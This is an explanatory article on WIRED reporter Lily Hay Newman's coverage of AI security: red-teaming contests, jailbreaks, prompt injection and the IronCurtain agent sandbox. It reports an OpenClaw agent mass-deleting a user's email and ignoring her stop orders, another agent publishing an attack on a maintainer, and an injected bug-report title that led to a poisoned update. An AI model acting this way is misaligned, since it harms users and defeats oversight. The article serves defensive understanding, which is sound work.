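# Lily Hay Newman's WIRED reporting on attacks on AI systems

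## Who Lily Hay Newman is and what she covers

Lily Hay Newman is a senior writer at WIRED, the American technology magazine, where she covers information security, digital privacy and hacking. Since at least 2019, her coverage has included attacks that use artificial intelligence and attacks on AI systems.

Newman came to WIRED from the online magazine Slate, where she was a technology reporter and the staff writer for Future Tense, a joint project of Slate, the New America Foundation (a Washington think tank) and Arizona State University. InfoconDB's *Lily Hay Newman*, a short biography in a database of hacker conferences, also lists work in Gizmodo, Fast Company, IEEE Spectrum and Popular Mechanics, and gives her title at WIRED as staff writer, presumably an earlier rank. Newman calls herself a "security reporter" on her Mastodon profile.

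AI is only one part of what Newman covers. In July 2025 her WIRED colleague Matt Burgess posted a story they had written together about Britain's new age checks for online pornography. Burgess (2025) noted a surge of interest in VPNs, which hide where a user is connecting from. Another story she co-wrote covered a US Justice Department warrant ordering SpaceX to seize and disable Starlink satellite equipment at a scam compound in Myanmar. A reporter with this background tends to ask who could abuse a chatbot and what they would get, as she would with a browser or a satellite dish.

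### Two kinds of AI story

In an attack made with AI, the attacker uses AI as a tool against a person or an ordinary computer system. Deepfakes are the familiar example. They are images, video or speech that someone has fabricated or altered with AI to pass for real. In *To Fight Deepfakes, Researchers Built a Smarter Camera*, Newman (2019) covered a proposed defence from security researchers at New York University, who were developing a digital camera that creates a secure watermark whenever it takes a picture. Forgeries are usually detected by examining a suspicious image for traces of tampering, which gets harder as the forgeries improve. If the camera adds a watermark at the moment of capture, the checker only has to establish whether that mark is intact. However, a missing mark proves little while most cameras don't add one.

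AI-written phishing is also part of this subject. In his 2021 blog post *Using AI to Scale Spear Phishing*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier saw the danger less in the quality of the messages than in how many a sender could produce.

Someone who attacks an AI system wants it to reveal something private, produce something its makers forbade, or misuse the access its owner has given it. In *This AI Agent Is Designed to Not Go Rogue*, Newman (2026) reported on IronCurtain, an open source AI assistant from the security engineer Niels Provos. The article fits the category a little loosely, since an assistant can do damage without an attacker, but the defences overlap a good deal. Limits on what an assistant may do help whether it has misunderstood its owner or a stranger has tricked it.

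Some stories fall outside both kinds. Mozilla used an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview to look for vulnerabilities, or flaws that an attacker can use, in its Firefox browser. Firefox 150 shipped with fixes for 271 of them. The AI searched for flaws as a hacker would, but on the defender's behalf. Whether such a search counts as an attack depends on who runs it and what they do with the results.

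### Language models and agents

Most of the AI systems in these stories are built around a large language model, or LLM: a system that developers train on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. The software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next. In symbols, it supplies

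$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t),$$

where $x_1$ to $x_t$ are the tokens already there and $x_{t+1}$ is the next one. The software picks a token, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. A full answer is this step repeated hundreds or thousands of times. To turn such a model into a chatbot, developers train it further, so that helpful replies become more probable and replies that break the company's rules become less so.

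Training makes a model's harmful answers less probable, but not impossible, which matters for security. A conventional program can refuse a wrong password every time, but a model's refusal is a tendency learned in training, and an unusual enough request can weaken it. A jailbreak is user input that exploits this weakness to get the model to break its own safety rules. Companies often add separate filters around the model, but those have gaps too.

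A second weakness comes from the expression above. The developer's instructions, the user's question and the text of any web page the user wants summarised all end up in the same sequence $x_1, \dots, x_t$. Developers mark which part is which and train the model to respect the marks, but again it only tends to do so. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection. They hide instructions in a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user.

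The direct result of either attack on a plain chatbot is text. An attack on an AI agent can do more harm, because an agent is a model connected to tools and accounts so that it can act as well as answer. Krebs on Security (2026), journalist Brian Krebs's news site, describes agents as autonomous programs that can access a user's computer, files and online services and automate virtually any task.

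The program that runs the model gives it a list of tools, such as "search the inbox" or "send a message". When the model's output names a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the text, and runs the model again. Suppose a user asks an agent to find this month's invoices and forward them to an accountant. The model outputs a search command, the program runs the search and adds the emails it finds to the text, and the model outputs a command to forward them. One of those emails might come from a stranger and contain a line telling the agent to forward everything to a different address. That line would be in the same text as the user's request, and the agent already has permission to send mail.

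Krebs on Security fairly summarizes this by describing agents as blurring the line between "data and code". An email that a program would once only have displayed can work as a command to an agent. The same article describes agents as blurring the line between trusted co-worker and insider threat. This happens because an agent that logs in with an employee's credentials looks much like the employee to the employer's systems. The article's main example is OpenClaw, an open source agent that runs on the user's own computer and was previously called ClawdBot and Moltbot. It appeared in November 2025 and spread quickly. Newman's IronCurtain story came out within a few months of OpenClaw's appearance.

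### Which stories are hers

WIRED has several people writing about AI security, and readers often remember the magazine and forget the byline. Two of the AI stories discussed above definitely carry Newman's name:

- **28 May 2019:** *To Fight Deepfakes, Researchers Built a Smarter Camera*, in WIRED's security section.
- **By 4 March 2026:** *This AI Agent Is Designed to Not Go Rogue*, the IronCurtain story. The date is that of a link digest that credits her; the story itself may be slightly older.

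Neither story has a WIRED co-author. A library record lists Nasir Memon and Matthew Stamm as "secondary authors" of the 2019 story, but this looks like a cataloguing error. A Drexel News item (2019) with the same title as the story identifies Stamm as a Drexel engineering professor quoted in it. Memon is a computer scientist at New York University, where the camera came from, so he was almost certainly a source too.

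Other WIRED stories about AI and security circulate without an author's name, and their subject alone is not enough to attribute them to her. The magazine's audio feed lists no writer for *Microsoft's AI Red Team Has Already Made the Case for Itself*, about a team that has attacked machine learning systems since 2018 to make them safer. On 21 April 2026, a user of a link-sharing forum posted WIRED's *Mozilla Used Anthropic's Mythos to Find and Fix 271 Bugs in Firefox*, also without an author's name.

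A story's subject doesn't help much in guessing which WIRED reporter wrote it. Newman and Burgess both write about security, and their subjects overlap. Burgess lists his as cybercrime, privacy and surveillance. Will Knight covers artificial intelligence for the magazine and writes about some of the same attacks when he explains how models work and fail. The section label isn't a reliable guide either. The Microsoft story is clearly about security, but WIRED put the audio version in its business feed.

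Newman's work is most likely to be confused with Burgess's and Knight's on jailbreaks and prompt injection, because they wrote many of WIRED's best-known pieces on those subjects. For example, Burgess wrote the October 2024 story on Imprompter, an attack in which a prompt makes a chatbot extract personal details from a conversation and send them to the attacker. Simon Willison, a programmer who follows prompt injection closely, linked to the story at the time and credited Burgess by name (Willison, 2024).

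### What a news story reveals about its author

News reporters rarely state their opinions in a story, so anyone who wants to know what Newman thinks about AI security has to infer it. Some ways of doing this are reasonable, but they support weaker conclusions than people tend to draw.

Choice of subject is the easiest to observe. Both stories in the list are about someone building a defence. Newman may care more about repairs than about scares, but two stories seven years apart are too small a sample to show it. A reporter's subjects also depend on editors, who assign stories, and on researchers, who decide when to publish or launch something. A preference that persisted over dozens of articles would be much better evidence.

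For the camera story, Newman quoted Stamm, who worked at a different university from the camera's developers. This suggests that she wanted an assessment from somebody with less at stake in the project, which is good practice and a small point in favour of the story. The quotation alone doesn't show whether she agreed with Stamm, because reporters often quote people they disagree with, and they quote people they agree with partly to avoid making the argument themselves.

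The order of evidence also reflects somebody's judgement of what matters, because news stories conventionally put the most important material first. For example, before the work with Mythos, Mozilla had scanned Firefox with an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, which led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148. A writer could open with the 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, and readers would come away thinking about how many security holes a popular browser had. Opening with the jump from 22 to 271 would turn the same facts into a story about how fast AI is improving, though the two scans may have differed in scope as well as in model. The order is still imperfect evidence of the writer's own judgement, because editors move paragraphs around.

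Headlines are the worst evidence of all, since editors usually write them. In *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior*, Schneier (2026) uses "genie behavior" to mean an AI system completing a task in a way the person who set it didn't want or intend. He objects to a September 2026 New York Times headline that described OpenAI's systems as having meddled with US government sites "after going rogue". He argues that the phrase takes responsibility away from whoever gave the system its task, often the AI company itself. He also complains that almost any unintended behavior now counts as "hacking".

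These two complaints probably have different targets. "Going rogue" was in the headline, so an editor most likely chose it. But in the body of the article, which Schneier quotes, the reporters also wrote that OpenAI's technology was trying to "hack" the Education Department's website to gather data, and they are responsible for that word.

The headline on Newman's IronCurtain story uses the same idiom, *Designed to Not Go Rogue*. A reader who agrees with Schneier may dislike it, perhaps rightly, but it would be unfair to treat it as Newman's own theory of why agents misbehave. Remarks in her own voice, from a talk or an interview, would be better evidence of her views than inferences from her reporting. InfoconDB lists her as a conference presenter but doesn't give the title of a talk.

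## Red teaming: testing AI by attacking it

AI red teaming means attacking an AI system, or provoking it into harmful output, so that its makers can fix what fails. The name comes from computer security, where a red team plays the intruder and a blue team defends. Red teaming is probably the part of AI security closest to Newman's usual beat, since the testers are hackers who have permission to attack the system.

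Traditional tests are mostly repeatable. If a tester sends a server the same malformed request twice, the server generally fails twice. A language model's output varies between runs, so a prompt that fails now may work on the tenth try. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If an attack works 1% of the time, an attacker who makes 100 independent tries has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A tester therefore learns very little from a single failed attempt, while an attacker who can automate the retries has a good chance of exploiting the weakness.

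AI red teams also count more things as failures than traditional teams, which mostly try to steal data or take control of a machine. In an August 2023 blog post, Microsoft included stereotyping, glorified violence and made-up facts, even when an ordinary user with no bad intent triggers them. Such failures are much harder to define than a stolen password file, because reasonable people disagree about whether an answer is biased. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University surveyed the field and concluded that significant questions remained about what "red teaming" means for AI.

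### Microsoft's team

Newman probably wrote WIRED's August 2023 story about Microsoft's AI red team. Microsoft set up the team in 2018, four years before ChatGPT's release. A first-person account in SC Media describes its mandate as using any means necessary to make AI systems fail. At first the team worked on adversarial machine learning, which includes stealing a model or poisoning its training data. In 2020 Microsoft and the research organisation MITRE published a catalogue of such attacks for security analysts.

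Chatbots expanded red teaming to what Microsoft calls responsible AI, which includes fairness, privacy and reliability as well as security. Testers now probe both the base model, such as GPT-4, to learn what people could misuse it for, and the finished product, with its search engine, filters and hidden instructions. A model that works well on its own can still fail once a company connects it to other software.

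By October 2024 the team had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the threat model behind this work. For each finding, the team records the system, the actor (not necessarily an attacker), the techniques used, the weakness that let them work and the harm that followed.

One of the paper's five case studies concerns a video-processing AI application that used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool. That version had a well-known flaw called server-side request forgery, which lets an attacker make a server send requests on their behalf, including to internal systems that outsiders can't reach. In the team's terms, the actor was a hostile user, the weakness was an old component, and the harm was that the user could gain privileges on the system. The attack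 doesn't depend on a language model, and the usual remedy is an update. In another case, the team looked at how a chatbot replied to a user in distress. The same template fits, with that user as the actor, but a software update can't settle what a good reply would be.

The paper draws eight lessons, in paraphrase:

1. Start from what the system can do and where people will use it. A model that summarises patient records can do more damage than the same model helping with short stories.
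2. Simple attacks often work. Researchers can calculate exactly how to alter an input to fool a model, but real attackers seldom need to.
3. Red teaming is not benchmarking. A benchmark scores a model on harms that somebody has already defined, while a red team also looks for new ones.
4. Automation lets a team cover more ground.
5. People remain essential, particularly for judging specialist subjects, other cultures and emotional conversations.
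6. Responsible-AI harms are common but hard to measure.
7. Language models make existing security risks worse and add new ones.
8. Nobody will ever finish securing an AI system.

Red teaming involves some tension between automation and human judgement. In its January 2025 summary of the paper, Microsoft handles this by having software such as PyRIT, its open source testing toolkit, write prompts and score replies, while experts judge subjects like medicine or chemical weapons. Although the eighth lesson sounds defeatist, the company uses it to recommend repeating the cycle of attacking and fixing until an attack costs more than it is worth.

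These lessons are sensible, but they come from a company's account of its own work, and five chosen cases can't show how often the team's findings delayed a launch or changed a product.

### The trouble with Bing Chat

Microsoft's own 2023 example supports this doubt. The company wrote that dozens of experts spent hundreds of hours probing Bing Chat, its search chatbot, before release. In *Microsoft explains how it's red-teaming GPT-4 and other AI models*, The Decoder found this an odd example to boast about. Bing Chat had produced abusive replies soon after launch, and Microsoft had to reduce the number of chats it allowed. OpenAI, which supplied the underlying model, had reportedly warned Microsoft against launching so early.

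It's a good objection, though it could apply to either the testers or the managers. The testers may have missed abusive behaviour that the public found within days, or they may have reported it and managers launched anyway. Outsiders can't tell which happened, because Microsoft's post says the findings informed its safeguards but doesn't list them. The post does recommend limiting "conversational drift" as a defence, which is close to the purpose of the cap on chats, so Microsoft may have learned that defence from its users.

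A company's statement that it red-teamed a product is weak evidence that the product is safe. Readers would also need to know what the team found and what the company did about it.

### Two thousand hackers in Las Vegas

Public events let outsiders do some of the testing. According to Fortune's *White House is working with hackers to jailbreak ChatGPT's safeguards* (2023), the biggest grew out of a March 2023 workshop in Austin, where community college students tried to hack an AI model. Sven Cattell, who founded the AI Village at the DEF CON hacking conference, helped lead the workshop. Government officials took an interest, and that August the AI Village and two nonprofits, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence, held a much larger version at DEF CON in Las Vegas.

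Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, the organisers' press release, reports 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations. Its text gives 164,208 messages, slightly fewer than the headline. Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop to attempt up to 21 challenges against models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The challenges included getting a model to do a sum wrong and making it insist that an invented ocean or mountain range existed.

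The results came out in April 2024. Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) put the success rate at 15.5%, or 2,702 conversations. However, ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* describes the same 2,702 as submissions, of which judges accepted only some. If so, the true rate was lower. The differences between challenges are more informative. Judges accepted 76% of submissions for faulty maths, 61% for false geography and 45% for legal misinformation. ITPro Today concluded that chatbots were rather hard to trick into breaking their rules but very easy to lead into error.

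All 580 attempts that told a model to ignore its previous instruction failed, while requests for a story or a poem succeeded much more often. One participant just asked for Florida's GDP in the year 2500 and got a figure. That hardly seems like an attack, and the organisers' report conceded that attacks are hard to distinguish from acceptable use. A company that tries to filter out attacks may therefore also block legitimate requests, such as a novelist asking for help with a story.

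The data are not suitable for ranking developers. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), which reprints part of the report, notes that the organisers did not label the models' outputs by company. Some developers also supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied systems with extra layers of protection.

### The government's contest and the missing report

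A year later, the US government backed a red-teaming contest. Newman (2024) covered the call for volunteers on 21 August in *The US Government Wants You—Yes, You—to Hunt Down Generative AI Flaws*. Two days later, Axios' *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI* (2024) explained that Humane Intelligence was working with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes technical standards. Anyone in the United States interested in red teaming could enter an online round. The best would then attack AI office software in person at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, that October.

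The online round was part of a NIST pilot called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), written by people involved in the exercises, puts enrolment at 457. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025).

Its three tasks were designed to sound trivial. Red teamers tried to make one application reveal television spoilers, which stood in for private or dangerous information. They tried to make a meal planner ignore dietary needs, which stood in for harms from personalised AI such as bias. They also tried to make a travel guide state falsehoods confidently. An application also failed if it withheld something harmless. This is a good rule, because otherwise a chatbot that refused every question would get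 a perfect score.

NIST compared red teaming with a fixed list of prompts and with ordinary use. On a ten-point scale where higher means riskier, the full report from NIST (2025) gives these scores for three example applications, based on annotators' judgements alone:

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel guide | 0.72 | 3.52 | 3.06 |
| TV spoilers | 2.29 | 3.75 | 3.58 |
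| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.74 | 3.56 |

NIST warns against comparing one application with another, but comparing methods on a single application is more reasonable. Red teamers exposed more risk than the fixed prompts in two of the three applications. The fixed prompts exposed more in the meal planner, perhaps because they already included difficult cases such as a coeliac patient, a nut allergy and a request for burgers "the more raw, the better". Ordinary users exposed about as much risk as the red teamers in all three applications, which supports Microsoft's decision to test for accidents as well as attacks.

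Across all three kinds of testing, the calibrated judgements included 49 guardrail violations and 218 cases without one. In the uncalibrated set, annotators couldn't decide on 111 cases. Since trained annotators had trouble judging cases about spoilers and hamburgers, they will presumably have more trouble judging political bias.

The in-person round took place on 24–26 October 2024 at CAMLIS, the Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security. Kennedy and colleagues write that the organisers drew the red teamers from the 30 best scorers online and split them into two teams. Four companies or other owners had offered their systems for testing. The teams attacked these systems under six risk categories from AI 600-1, NIST's guide to generative AI risks, and also assessed whether the guide was useful for this kind of testing. In a blog post called *Red Teaming 2*, one participant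 remarked that developers now had to worry that a humanities PhD could break their models.

WIRED reported some of the results in August 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of that story, *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the teams found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. The targets included Meta's Llama model and Synthesia's generator of video avatars. Llama, for example, gave information about joining terrorist groups when asked in certain languages other than English. The testers also found some of NIST's categories too vague to apply.

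NIST never published the report on this round. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials held it back to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. *unofficial publication* (2025), a September post by the participant who wrote *Red Teaming 2*, hints at the same explanation by pointing out that the report was due in January 2025. The evidence is decent but comes mostly from anonymous sources, and NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. A former NIST employee also said that publishing such work had been very difficult under President Biden, so the change of government may be only part of the reason.

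The report still seems to be unpublished. Kennedy and colleagues' October 2025 paper describes the exercise but doesn't list the 139 methods, and it identifies the agency involved only as an "undisclosed U.S. government partner". NIST's report a month later covers the ARIA pilot. The four owners had people at the exercise and could presumably fix the problems they saw. Everyone else using similar models learned much less, and the count of 139 is hard to interpret without knowing how serious each method was or how reliably it worked.

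### Sven Cattell's objection

Cattell, who helped organise AI red teaming, is also a blunt critic of it. His essay appears in a chapter titled "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit" in the *Hackers' Almanack* that DEF CON published after its 2024 conference. News coverage, such as Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025), reduced his more careful argument to the claim that red teaming misses "unknown unknowns".

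Cattell thinks the purpose of red teaming is to find unknown problems. He complains that when governments demand it for AI, companies in practice run a set of evaluations, which test only for known problems, and report the scores. No single team, whether at Microsoft or NIST, can imagine every use of a general-purpose model. Outsiders also can't properly test a model unless its makers have stated clearly what it should do. Developers are supposed to do this in a model card, a document describing a model's abilities and limits, but Cattell finds most model cards inadequate.

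He wants AI companies to adopt disclosure programmes, which software companies have used for decades. Anyone who finds a flaw can report it at any time, sometimes for a reward, and the company has to deal with it. Goldman (2025) noted in *AI security risks are in the spotlight* that language models had no public database of flaws like the one for ordinary software.

Cattell had already tried a small version. At DEF CON in August 2024, 495 hackers tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes how a panel from the model's own safety programme judged their reports. A single bad answer no longer earned the top rewards. *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, by a winner from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the real target was the model card.

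Suppose a developer promises in a model card that a model refuses at least 95% of toxic questions about minority groups. One toxic reply doesn't disprove this, because the promise allows for some. But if a tester asks 200 such questions and gets 20 toxic replies, the result is hard to attribute to chance. A model that met the promise would average at most 10, and would give 20 or more about 0.3% of the time, assuming independent answers and fairly chosen questions. The CSET winner instead showed that OLMo would confidently summarise laws that did not exist. The Allen Institute then added a warning about professional advice to the card, while no one can trace even a modest change like this to most of the 2023 conversations.

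In GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, an official named Przybocki defends red teaming, arguing that human testers can reveal previously unknown effects. Kennedy and colleagues accept that red teaming is no "silver bullet", but they think a large and varied public team will find harms that a company's own staff would miss. Both points are fair, and the ARIA scores give them some support, but neither addresses Cattell's point about what happens after the event, when the testers have left and the developer changes the model.

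Cattell wants AI systems to be expensive to break and any break to be short-lived, which is nearly Microsoft's goal too. Companies have also adopted some of what he recommends. Soon after the 2023 challenge, Google announced in *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI* that it was extending its rewards for reported bugs to generative AI.

A shared reporting system is harder, because one trick may work on many companies' models. If a researcher publishes the trick after only one company has fixed it, the others are still exposed. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes a central body that would pass each report to every affected company and tell the public after a delay. In *Red Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) object to testing only systems that companies have already built. They want the public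 to help decide what counts as harm.

### Testing in 2026

Microsoft's team has kept widening its scope. Briefly's *This Microsoft security team stress-tests AI for its worst-case scenarios*, a digest of a March 2026 Fast Company article, quotes the team's Tori Westerhoff on work that ranges from single product features to the most advanced models. The team's concerns now include loss of control, where an AI system escapes human direction, which security departments had little reason to test for when the team started.

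Public contests have moved on to AI agents. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST, worked on a large one with the security company Gray Swan and others. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes the contest. CAISI also held three workshops in 2025 on monitoring AI systems after release. NIST's report on them (2026) records repeated calls for guidance on field studies and on tracking incidents. The unknown failures Cattell describes are most likely to appear after release, when users do things that no tester thought to try.

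## Jailbreaks, prompt injection and agents that act on their own

Red teams spend much of their time on jailbreaks and prompt injection, which people often confuse. A jailbreak gives the user something the maker has forbidden, while in prompt injection the user is usually the victim. Suppose a bakery gives its staff an email assistant and tells it never to write jokes. If an employee pleads with the assistant until it writes one, that's a jailbreak. It's prompt injection if a flour supplier hides a line in an invoice asking for a cat joke in every summary, and an employee who only wanted a summary of the day's emails gets a cat joke.

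Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, complained in March 2024 that people kept using it for jailbreaking. His test for prompt injection, which *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes, is whether an application has combined a developer's trusted text with untrusted text from someone else. A model that refused every harmful request could still follow an injected instruction to forward a user's mail to a stranger, because forwarding mail isn't harmful in itself.

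People don't always agree on what counts as a jailbreak. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic shut both off for all customers to comply. By Anthropic's account, officials believed they had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. Willison collected the details on his blog. According to Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the government's report, Fable refused to review deliberately flawed code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The testers then did some manual work to turn the output into scripts that test the patches. Moussouris said the model was working as intended. Officials had some reason to worry, since a script that checks whether a flaw is gone generally has to try to exploit it. But defenders need this kind of help, and it's hard to write a rule that allows them to get it without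 also helping attackers.

### Why prompt injection is hard to fix

Prompt injection takes its name from SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can stop this by sending the command and the form's contents separately, so the database never treats the contents as a command.

A language model doesn't separate instructions from data, since it reads everything as one sequence of tokens. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that developers may therefore never fully fix prompt injection. Training the model, marking the data and scanning for attacks only make an attack less likely to succeed. Blocking known phrases is especially weak, since an attacker can reword a request in endless ways.

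Research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, which Willison discussed in June 2026, helps explain why marking the text doesn't fully solve the problem. They found that models judge where a passage came from partly by its style, even when the labels around it show otherwise. When the researchers reworded attack texts to look less like a model's own reasoning, the attacks' average success rate fell from 61% to 10%, though a human reader would have seen almost no difference between the versions.

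Some models resist prompt injection much better than others. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts worked, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at 0.5%, an attacker who made 100 independent tries would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. Willison considers stopping 99% of attacks a failing grade in application security. He was writing about Claude Opus 4, which stopped 89% of injection attacks in Anthropic's own 2025 test with safeguards on.

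David C recommends assuming that some attacks will succeed and limiting what they can achieve. One simple rule, which he takes from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, the bakery's assistant couldn't open the payroll while reading the flour supplier's invoice, because the supplier can't open it. The rule is good, but it makes an email assistant less useful, because people want the assistant to act on what other people send.

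### What went wrong with OpenClaw

OpenClaw, an open source agent that spread quickly in early 2026, is most useful when it breaks that rule. Krebs on Security (2026) applies Willison's "lethal trifecta" to such agents: an attacker can steal private data from a system that can access it, reads untrusted content and can send messages out. An OpenClaw agent connected to a user's inbox meets all three conditions.

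The best-known incident involved no attacker. In late February, Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was trying out OpenClaw when it began deleting her email in bulk, even though she had told it to confirm before acting. Her messages ordering it to stop had no effect, and she had to run to the computer to halt it. Her instruction to confirm was only text in the model's input, and nothing outside the model enforced it.

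An attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant, shows how far the effects of a prompt injection can spread. Cline's developers had set up a model to sort bug reports, which anyone could file. On 28 January an attacker filed a report whose title contained an instruction to install some software. The attacker then used several other weaknesses to get a malicious package into an official Cline update. Thousands of people who had only installed the update ended up with a copy of OpenClaw that they hadn't asked for and that had full access to their computers.

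The third case is harder to classify. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib, rejected code from an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun, which then published an article attacking him. Shambaugh estimates in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. The agent's anonymous operator later came forward and denied ordering the attack. Another post on Shambaugh's blog, The Shamblog, reproduces the file that set the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down", but it contained no jailbreak and no order to harm anyone.

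Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the article without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. These are his own estimates, made without logs of what the operator typed, but his evidence that the agent acted without direction is fairly good. It worked for 59 hours without a long break and produced long posts faster than a person could have researched them.

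### Ordinary breaches at AI companies

Some OpenClaw users made an old kind of mistake that would be just as serious with a program that had no AI. They left the program's control panel open to the internet, where a stranger could read their passwords and months of private messages. The security tester Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of these panels in a quick search, and Niels Provos, IronCurtain's creator, cites a count of more than 40,000 exposed installations.

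Newman also covered a leak at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, with Burgess. *What is DeepSeek*, a University of Calgary student post, cites their WIRED story of 29 January 2025, *Exposed DeepSeek database revealed chat prompts and internal data*. Independent accounts support the main facts. Fortune (2025) reports that the security firm Wiz found the database "within minutes" and that it had no password. SecurityWeek reports that it held about a million log lines, including chat histories and the secret keys that programs use to log in. Wiz wrote to every DeepSeek address and LinkedIn profile it could find. It got no answer, according to Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online*, but the database was closed to outsiders within half an hour. Wiz thought others had probably already seen the data.

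Mercor, which supplies experts to help AI companies train their models, suffered a data breach in 2026. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) traces it to a poisoned update of LiteLLM, an open source tool that connects software to language models. Meta suspended its work with Mercor. A report carried by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre credits WIRED with the news of the suspension, but neither it nor TechRepublic names the WIRED writer, so attributing the story to Newman would require better evidence.

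One way to tell whether an attack depends on AI is to ask whether it would have worked on a company that sold shoes. An open database would leak a shoe seller's customer records just as easily, and a poisoned update to its software would do similar damage. The Cline attack did depend on AI, because it began with a model treating the title of a bug report as an instruction, but it then became a poisoned update, so one incident can involve both kinds of problem. Better-trained models wouldn't have prevented the ordinary breaches at AI companies, but those breaches still deserve attention because people type things into a chatbot that they would never tell a shoe seller.

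### How IronCurtain works

Newman's story *This AI Agent Is Designed to Not Go Rogue* covers an attempt to address the part of the problem that comes from the model. In *IronCurtain*, Provos says he watched with "awe and dread" as OpenClaw spread, and asked how he would build a personal assistant if security came first. He assumes the model will sometimes do the wrong thing, and puts the controls where the model can't reach them.

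When a user asks for something, IronCurtain has the model write a short program, which runs in a sealed environment with no access to files or the internet. The program can only send requests, such as "read this file", to a separate trusted process, which allows the request, denies it or asks the user. Some agents need a whole computer, so IronCurtain can also run an agent in a container with its own files but no network connection. The agent's requests still go through the trusted process.

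The user writes the policy in plain English, in a document Provos calls a constitution. In his example, the agent may do any local work with git, the program that tracks versions of code, but must ask before doing anything else with it. IronCurtain turns this into a fixed list of rules, under which the agent may save a change to the project's local history but must ask before sending it to a remote server. IronCurtain applies the list the same way every time, however persuasive the text the model has just read.

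A language model does the translation, which may seem to reintroduce the original problem. Help Net Security's *IronCurtain* describes the checks on it. One step generates test cases to find gaps and contradictions, another compares the rules with what the user meant, and a third revises them. Regardless of the translation, the agent can never touch its own policy or the log of its actions, and the system rejects any tool it doesn't recognise. A mistranslated rule would still be wrong every time, but a user could find and correct it, which is hard to do with a model that usually behaves well.

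Provos also keeps credentials away from the agent. An agent in a container gets a fake key for the online model it runs on. A program outside the container swaps in the real key as each request leaves. An attacker who took over the agent and told it to reveal the key would get only the fake one.

The fixed rules have one optional exception. To avoid constant questions, users can switch on a model that approves an action when their own words clearly asked for it. The model receives the user's request and a cleaned-up description of the action, but not the web pages or emails the agent has read. "Push my changes to origin" counts as approval for that push, while "go ahead" doesn't. Provos acknowledges that this model could wrongly approve something, and leaves it off by default.

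IronCurtain is a research prototype that shows these parts can be built and work together, which is useful because many agents offer only full access or complete isolation. It doesn't show how well the design withstands determined attackers. Provos's account mentions encouraging comments from two respected security engineers, Dino Dai Zovi and Michal Zalewski, but gives no results from attack tests. The features it lists cover files, git, web pages, web search and Signal messages, but not email. Yue needed a rule outside the model, but the prototype he describes couldn't have managed her inbox.

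The policy can also permit things the user will regret. Provos's example lets the agent run git's "checkout" command, which can discard unsaved work, without asking. Provos says IronCurtain can't prevent prompt injection or models' tendency to drift from their instructions over a long session. It limits the damage, and when it denies a request it gives the model the reason, which may bring the model back to the task.

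A more basic limit is that Provos calls an agent "secure" when its actions match the intentions of the person who prompted it. This protects the user much more than anyone else. MJ Rathbun's operator wrote to the agent, "you respond, dont ask me". An operator like that would probably have written a policy allowing the agent to publish freely, and IronCurtain would have enforced it.

### Is "going rogue" a fair description?

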